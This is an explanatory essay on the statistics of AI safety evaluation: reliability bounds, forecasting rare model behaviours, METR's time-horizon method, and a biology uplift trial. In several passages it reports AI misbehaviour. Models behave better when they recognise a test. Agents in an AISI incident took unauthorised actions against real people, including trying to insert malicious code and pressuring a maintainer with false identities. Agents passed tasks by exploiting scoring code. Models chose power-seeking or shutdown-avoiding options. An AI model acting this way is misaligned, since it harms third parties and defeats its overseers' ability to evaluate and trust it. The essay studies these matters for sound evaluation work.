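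In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as many later writers had assumed. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and cheaper computing had already made much longer simulated tests possible. They argued that as tests grow, the main constraint becomes doubt about the test itself, including whether the software that checks the results catches every failure.

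Designers can also avoid needing such extreme reliability from one component. The 1993 paper cites British nuclear industry guidelines that rule out assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate safety mechanisms. For the data-handling agent, a filter on outgoing messages could be the separate mechanism. If the agent leaked once in 1,000 uses and the filter missed one leak in 100, a leak would get through once in 100,000 uses, provided the two failed independently. In experiments, duplicate programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

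### What partial prior knowledge can add

An assessor may be able to justify a few beliefs about an agent's failure rate but not an entire prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only those few beliefs. Its result comes from the least favourable of all the priors consistent with them.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example that fits the agent well. An assessor is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to know how confident to be, after n clean tests, that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Call the two rates ε and b, and the initial confidence θ. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at ε, the worst rate that the belief allows, and the other 25% just above b, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. The confidence after n clean runs is then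 at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

After 1,000 clean runs, this rises from 75% to 76.6%. Reaching 95% takes about 20,500 runs, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three for the same rate. The prior knowledge usefully reduces the testing needed by about a third, but it still takes tens of thousands of runs.

The method also shows how much a convenient prior can contribute to a result without assessors noticing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many failure-free demands would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 would also be failure-free. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in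 10,000. With the least favourable prior that matches those three probabilities, the answer is 46,861. Most of the apparent strength of the 4,602 demands therefore came from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which few assessors could defend.

### When more clean runs lower confidence

Salako and Zhao show that a clean run is not always good news once the assessor doubts that the runs are independent. A long clean record may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the test cases were too easy or that the checker missed the failures.

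An invented example, simpler than their model, shows the effect. An assessor assigns a 75% probability to the agent failing once in 100,000 uses and 20% to it failing slightly more than once in 10,000. The remaining 5% goes to the agent failing more than once in 10,000 uses in a way that this test can never reveal. The table gives the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no worse than one in 10,000. For comparison, the middle column assumes that the assessor trusts the test completely and assigns that 5% to the second possibility instead.

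| Clean runs | Test trusted completely | 5% chance that the test cannot reveal failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 84.6% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84.7% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 42.8% |

As runs without a failure accumulate, confidence that the agent is good rises to about 90% and then falls. Even a good agent that fails once in 100,000 runs should fail about three times in 300,000. By then, a perfect record is less likely from a good agent than from a test that cannot detect the failure.

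Confidence does not collapse in this way if the assessor has reason to think the system might have no faults, since a faultless system would also run indefinitely without failing. Salako and Zhao consider faultlessness plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning. The same reasoning seems to apply to language models.

### Extrapolating from near misses

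The calculations above use only whether each run failed. Tests of a language model can provide more information, because its answers to the same request vary. It may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. Two requests that the model refused in testing may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a billion and one in a hundred.

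These small probabilities matter because they add up. If each of ten million requests had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a leak, at least one leak would be almost certain. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to produce a leak, so the researchers forecast how high the riskiest request's chance of a leak will be as the number of requests grows.

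They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, holds that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form. The share of requests scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is large:

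ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Let Q(n) be the score that only one request in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and so

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger values of n.

Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 requests leaks data once in 10,000 answers and the worst of 1,000 leaks once in 1,000. As powers of ten, these rates are 10^-4 and 10^-3, so the exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a ratio of 0.75. The straight line implies that it shrinks by the same ratio with every further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 100,000 requests would then leak in about 2% of answers, and the worst of ten million in about 11%. If the ratio were 0.8, the ten-million figure would be 6%, and if it were 0.7, it would be 19%. A ratio fitted to only ten points could easily be off by 0.05.

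To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to several Claude models. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling answers. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

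The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. They forecast whether any request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

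The researchers also tried to forecast behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, which gave a model various jobs and personalities, and measured the probability that it would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the smaller test set raised that probability above one half, forecasts of the highest probability in the larger set were off by an average of 14 percentage points. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

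The method has two important gaps for the company with ten million planned uses. The experiments extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the company needs to extrapolate four, from 1,000 requests to ten million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they could not check this and gave no error bars with their forecasts. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas people who want to misuse a model will change their requests once they see what fails.

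### Revised models and different users

A test record without failures applies only to the version tested. Developers often find a failure, correct it and test again. Salako and Muhammad report an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume that the correction changed nothing, than to restart the count from zero. Under that assumption, 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be free of failure requires, with the uniform prior, 9,229 demands in total after one failure and 13,855 after two, compared with 4,602 when no failures are recorded.

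Even this assumes that the correction did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction could make a program. Corrections also bring diminishing returns, because testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first. In data from one command-and-control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour across many tasks, so the assumption that retraining did no harm needs more support than the same assumption about a small repair to a conventional program.

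An agent that showed no dangerous behaviour in testing can still behave dangerously with different users, even if the model stays the same. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from a skilled attacker, who makes the agent leak data 5% of the time, and the agent never leaks data for anyone else. The overall rate is one leak in 20,000 uses, or 500 in ten million. A test of 1,000 runs that perfectly matched real use would contain about one attack and would show no leaks 95% of the time. If the evaluators spent the same 1,000 runs on attacks alone, they would see about 50 leaks. They would then know about the weakness, but to estimate the overall leak rate they would also need to know how common attackers are, which no test of the agent can measure.

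### When a system recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A capable model may detect a test from details such as invented companies or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the test runs and the real uses are not exchangeable, even if the evaluators have closely matched the topics and the users.

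Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and never leaks data in those. Only 100 of the 1,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the runs give no upper bound, and adding a million more of the same kind would not change that. The evaluators would need to know how often the agent recognises tests and whether this changes what it does, which they cannot learn from the count of clean runs.

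Testing can also overstate the danger, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things it would not do if it thought real people were involved. An incident in July 2026 raised this possibility.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes tests of seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the investigation found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

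Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) included unauthorised actions, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. But AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten affected runs and the other five models for none.

| Models | Affected runs | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
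| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The pooled figure does not describe any of the models, because it depends on how many runs each one got. With the same rates and an equal number of runs per model, it would have been 3.4%. The last row has the same problem. If its 44 runs were split about equally among the five models, each had about nine, and nine runs without the behaviour put a 95% upper bound of 28% on a model's rate. Pooling makes Mythos 5 look safer than its own record suggests and hides how little is known about the five models in the last row.

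Even the interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. However, agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

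The 20.9% figure also does not apply to the public versions of these models, which people use with the filters on. AISI has not established when the agents understood that their targets were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. The figure shows that the behaviour can happen under the test conditions, and that it was more common there than one in a thousand.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. It noticed the incident only because general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. It had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran, and is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it missed.

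## METR's time horizon and the statistical model behind it

Benchmark scores are a poor record of AI progress over several years, because a benchmark that separates today's systems was usually too hard for older ones and will soon be too easy for newer ones. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, addresses this by measuring tasks by how long they take skilled humans. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's figures of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

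The chart of these horizons is often cited in arguments about AI. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), it helped spur the campaign to slow AI development. But the plotted horizons are estimates that depend on which tasks METR chose, how long METR thinks they take people, and a curve with two parameters.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable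 human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

The agent then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task that takes people a time t. The two unknowns, h and β, differ from one AI system to the next. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability q gives

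t = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Take an agent with h = 10 hours and β = 0.6. Then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is 0.099, and the 80% horizon is just under one hour. With β = 1.2 and the same h, it would be 3 hours 9 minutes.

| Task length | Success with β = 0.6 | Success with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97.9% | 99.95% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 30% | 16% |

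A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 10 hours, not to how long the agent works alone, as people often assume. The agent usually finishes much faster. Its 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

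The 80% horizon is read off the same two-parameter curve rather than measured separately. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that an agent that improves on tasks it rarely solves can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the curve gets flatter. A safety evaluator might prefer a 99% horizon, but Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

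### Where the error bars come from

METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The confidence interval comes from a three-level bootstrap. The software draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then redraws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

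Lee explains that the upper end is so uncertain because METR needs both tasks that an agent can solve and harder ones that it can't to bracket the agent's ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours comes from extending the logistic curve past the data, to more than twice the length of any task.

The bootstrap accounts for sampling uncertainty. Every refit uses the same curve shape and the same human times, so an error in either affects all of them.

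### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

METR's code contained a mistake of this kind until 3 March 2026. The software was supposed to find the h and β that made the observed results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty pulled every slope towards zero and made every curve too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. Correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In a note for METR that month, Alexander Barry examined how much the other, defensible choices matter. He used a sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time to see how far the answer moves. He concentrated on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so the fewest tasks near its limit.

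The logistic curve fits easy tasks poorly because it predicts near-certain success on very short ones, which real agents occasionally fail. The logarithmic score penalizes a failure ten times as heavily if the curve gave it a 0.1% chance than if it gave it 50%, so the fit flattens the curve to reduce such penalties. Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this could only improve its record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could be steeper without the easy failures and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

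Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates, including curves with thicker tails, a rolling average and a logistic curve with one slope for all AI systems. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on it, deliberately or not. Most systems' 50% horizons change by only 5% to 10% when METR leaves out the public tasks, but Opus 4.6's falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, account for almost all of the drop. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts on four of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple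 checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation problems. Barry thinks that the gain is probably genuine and that a few tasks can move a horizon by hours.

### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's length as exactly known. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. For experts' estimates, the factor is 4. Averaging several attempts reduces this error. Under the same noise model, the mean of four successful attempts is within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length in 80% of cases. But when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the horizons of the strongest systems depend most on these long tasks.

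Random errors in estimated length skew toward overestimates among the tasks labelled longest, because very long tasks are scarce in the suite. A task labelled 16 hours is more likely to be a shorter one that somebody overestimated than a longer one that somebody underestimated. An agent that solves an overestimated task gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

Barry tested the size of this effect in two ways. Cutting every length above eight hours down to eight lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't be responsible for the long horizons. The second test used a method called SIMEX, which estimates the effect of existing noise by adding more. Barry created 200 copies of the data at each of several levels of extra noise, fitted the curve to each copy and recorded how the horizon grew. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data probably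 already contain multiplied the horizon by about 1.57 on the fitted trend. Extending that trend back to zero noise divides the original horizon by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes. This extrapolation is shaky because the same amount of added noise left the horizon unchanged in some copies and raised it by 150% in others. Barry would not rule out a true correction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

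| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11h 59m |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9h |
| Use one slope for all AI systems | about 8h 20m |
| Correct for noise in human times | 7h 38m |
| Leave out public tasks | 7h 11m |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5h 20m |

All six figures lie between 5 and 66 hours, which METR finds somewhat reassuring, and none is above 12 hours. Sampling error could have moved the estimate either way, but nearly all of these changes lower it, so about 8 hours seems easier to defend than 12. If a developer had set a safety threshold at a 10-hour horizon, the choice of analysis would have determined whether Opus 4.6 exceeded it.

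### Choosing a curve by how well it predicts

Cross-validation is an empirical way to choose between curves. The analyst hides part of the data, fits each curve to the rest and checks which one best predicts the hidden part. METR hid one task family at a time. For each AI system and each family, Barry fitted the curve without that system's attempts at that family, predicted its success on those tasks, and scored the predictions by squared error and by the logarithmic score. Hiding single tasks would have been too easy a test, because a near-copy of the hidden task would often have remained in the data.

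The logistic curve with one slope for all systems did best on both scores. Estimating a separate slope for each system fits past results more closely, but most of the differences between slopes seem to be noise. Pulling the slopes towards their common average would therefore have improved the predictions, but the regularisation error in METR's code pulled them towards zero. Several other curves scored almost as well as the best one. The hidden families contained no tasks over 30 hours either, so good scores are not evidence that a curve has the right shape beyond that point.

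Nguyen and Fithian took the shared-slope curve as the one to beat, and used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The logistic formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose the shape, with the only condition that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. Their simpler model is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t),

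where α is the ability of the AI system and f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. Every system shares the same f. METR had tried splines before without beating the straight line, but had fitted a separate one to each system.

The second model comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. It replaces f(log₂ t) with a difficulty for each task, which adds two shifts to the value f gives for the task's length: one shared by the task's family and one specific to the task. Two 20-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty. The model also allows for correlation between an agent's repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, an agent should pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. The actual share is 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information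 than eight separate observations.

In cross-validation, both models had better average scores than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

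Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Barry had found that reasonable changes leave the horizons of recent systems inside their intervals, but this result shows that we cannot assume the same for older ones. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis does little to help determine whether Opus 4.6's horizon is 8 hours or 12.

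### Attempts in which the agent cheats

METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find attempts that passed by cheating, such as by exploiting the scoring code. Human reviewers then decide how to score those attempts. No statistical rule determines this decision, and with a capable agent the decision can matter more than the choice of curve.

In a hypothetical set of 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, 8 succeed without cheating, 6 fail and 6 involve cheating. The success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 57% if the evaluator drops them and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. With β at 0.6 and no other data, the 50% horizon would be 8, 26 or 66 hours, respectively.

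Counting cheating as failure measures how much honest work the agent delivers, but it probably understates the agent's ability, because an agent that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the task properly. Dropping the attempts assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes overstates its skill at the task, though an evaluator worried about agents that get round restrictions would not want to discard those attempts. An evaluator can publish all three horizons, along with the number of attempts affected, since a single horizon would not show these differences.

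### Why doubling times are steadier than horizons

METR cares more about the rate of growth than about any one system's horizon, and most of the errors above affect the rate less. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too. The whole line on the chart would move up by one doubling and keep its slope.

Errors that grow with task length do change the slope, and the effect is larger over shorter periods. A 10,000-fold range of task lengths contains about 13 doublings. If METR overestimates the longest tasks by a factor of two and gets the shortest right, one of those 13 is false, and the doubling time is about 8% too short. Over a single year with three measured doublings, one false doubling would make the true doubling time six months instead of four. Kwa's note for METR relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that errors in the estimated lengths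 of the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting such attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, it would underestimate the lengths of those tasks by a growing amount, and the doubling time could change. The post leaves this possibility open, and testing it requires data that METR had not published.

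Changing the tasks can also change the trend. In January 2026 METR went from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new evaluation software at the same time. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. METR had run several systems with both the old and the new software, and found that the software explained only a small part of the change. It concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it was therefore estimating a slightly different trend.

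By May 2026 that suite was nearly exhausted, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published results from a new suite, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is a little faster than the four months usually quoted before. The difference is smaller than the one METR got in January from changing its tasks, so it is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

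Even a trustworthy doubling time does not determine how time horizons will grow in the future. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found four growth curves that fit METR's earlier data about equally well but diverge beyond it.

### What human time leaves out

Even if METR estimates the horizon well, its construct validity depends on whether it measures what people usually take it to measure, which is how much of a professional's work an AI could do.

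Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing about how well AI systems do real work, because the tasks are artificial and the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the first point. Its original paper lists ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The paper also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Later work found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their results as a whole than when automatic tests scored them.

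The horizon also depends heavily on the field. Kwa reports that it was similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. In some fields, such as answering questions about videos, METR found that task length only weakly predicts success. A 50% horizon means very little there, since a fitted curve will cross 50% somewhere whether or not long tasks are harder. For METR's software tasks the relationship is strong overall. This answers part of Witkin's objection by showing that human time helps predict what agents can do on tasks of this type, but it doesn't show the same for other types.

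The November results also suggest that an AI that can finish a week-long programming task may still be poor at judging which tasks are worth that much time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

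### Whether capability has a scale

Another objection would apply even if the tasks were perfectly realistic. In a 2026 post that Nguyen and Fithian cite, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis claims that capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, a given difference represents the same amount wherever it occurs. Test results can rank AI systems by capability, but they can't measure how far apart the systems are.

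Suppose three systems, released a year apart, have horizons of one, two and four hours. Progress is speeding up if we measure it in hours, since the second improvement is twice the first, but it is steady if we measure it in doublings, since each improvement is one doubling. Measuring by the ability α in Nguyen and Fithian's models gives a third answer wherever f is not a straight line. All three measures put the systems in the same order, and further testing of the systems would not show which measure gives the real amount of progress.

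Item-response theory puts abilities on an interval scale only because the analyst assumes that a logistic curve links ability to success. Under that assumption, the predictions stay the same if the analyst adds a constant to every ability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by the same factor and adjusts β to match, but they change if the scale is transformed nonlinearly. If the analyst also replaces the logistic curve with a suitably transformed one, the predictions are again exactly the same.

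The objection applies to claims about the size of improvements in capability, such as the claim that AI improved as much in 2025 as in the two years before. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this problem arises in practice. Systems crossed it quickly, and on METR's chart this looks like as much progress as a tenfold rise anywhere else. The objection does not apply to the statement that an agent completes half of the four-hour tasks in a given suite. Hours are a good unit for tasks, and the growth of the horizon in hours is a fact about the suite.

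Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons track the rescaled abilities from their second model almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they track that model's own time horizons. METR's number may therefore be a better measure of general ability on the suite than of the length of task an agent can do. This doesn't affect its use for ranking systems, but it is a reason to be more cautious about interpreting a 10-minute horizon as a literal task length.

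### OpenAI's record on its own research tasks

OpenAI has published how often its coding agents succeed on tasks from its own researchers, so outsiders can now compare METR's time horizon with real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The figure from similar data at Google is about nine minutes. Naam puts the horizons implied by METR's chart at 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

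Those implied horizons are Naam's predictions, not METR's measurements. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The comparison also uses the 80% level, where METR's curve is least reliable.

OpenAI's raw success rates, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), allow a rougher but more direct comparison. The last two columns below come from fitting METR's formula exactly to the two success rates in each row, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

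| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Latest figures, November 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2h 13m | 16 minutes |

The 80% column is an extrapolation far below the shortest task in either band, so it deserves little weight. Still, the 50% horizon is only about two hours, and a 40-hour work week is 18 times as long.

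Part of the gap comes from whose time each side counts. METR's task times are for people new to a project, who take much longer than people who work on it every day. Naam cites estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. At that rate, a 40-hour task on METR's scale is a 4-hour task for an OpenAI researcher, and most of the factor of 18 disappears. The rest could easily come from the messiness of real work, which METR had warned about. Kwa wrote in a note for METR that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to an AI. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against reading the chart that way, but much weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly.

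Naam also argues, from the 80% horizon between June and October, that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the chart suggests. In the table, the implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 from March to the latest figures, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3. OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, and the fitted curve became flatter. The 80% trend is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, while the 50% trend is more relevant to someone who can easily check the results and try again.

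Neither number describes a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have given the agents different work as the agents improved. Success also varies widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If the agents did only these two types of work and got no better at either, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 50% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52%. If researchers instead gave better agents harder problems, the overall rate would understate the improvement. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem, but it consists of tasks that nobody needed done. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR study that makes a larger claim, that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of AI development at Anthropic. The same difficulty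 in comparing like with like affects that claim.

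## A biology trial with a null result, and thresholds that could not be ruled out

Some developers define their safety thresholds for biology in terms of uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with AI than without it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. A benchmark that tests a model alone can't measure uplift. The most direct measurement is a randomised trial in which only half of the participants get to use AI. Such a trial can easily end without a clear answer, and the developer still has to choose its safeguards.

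### Four successes out of 77, and five out of 76

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 chosen at random had the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual misuse filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attempt five tasks that used harmless materials and together imitated part of the work of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

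The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success on all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved it. The risk ratio, the first success rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value was 0.76, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

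Language models help novices much more with on-screen work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The two studies are compatible, because laboratory work also needs manual skill and judgement. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

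### What a trial of this size could detect

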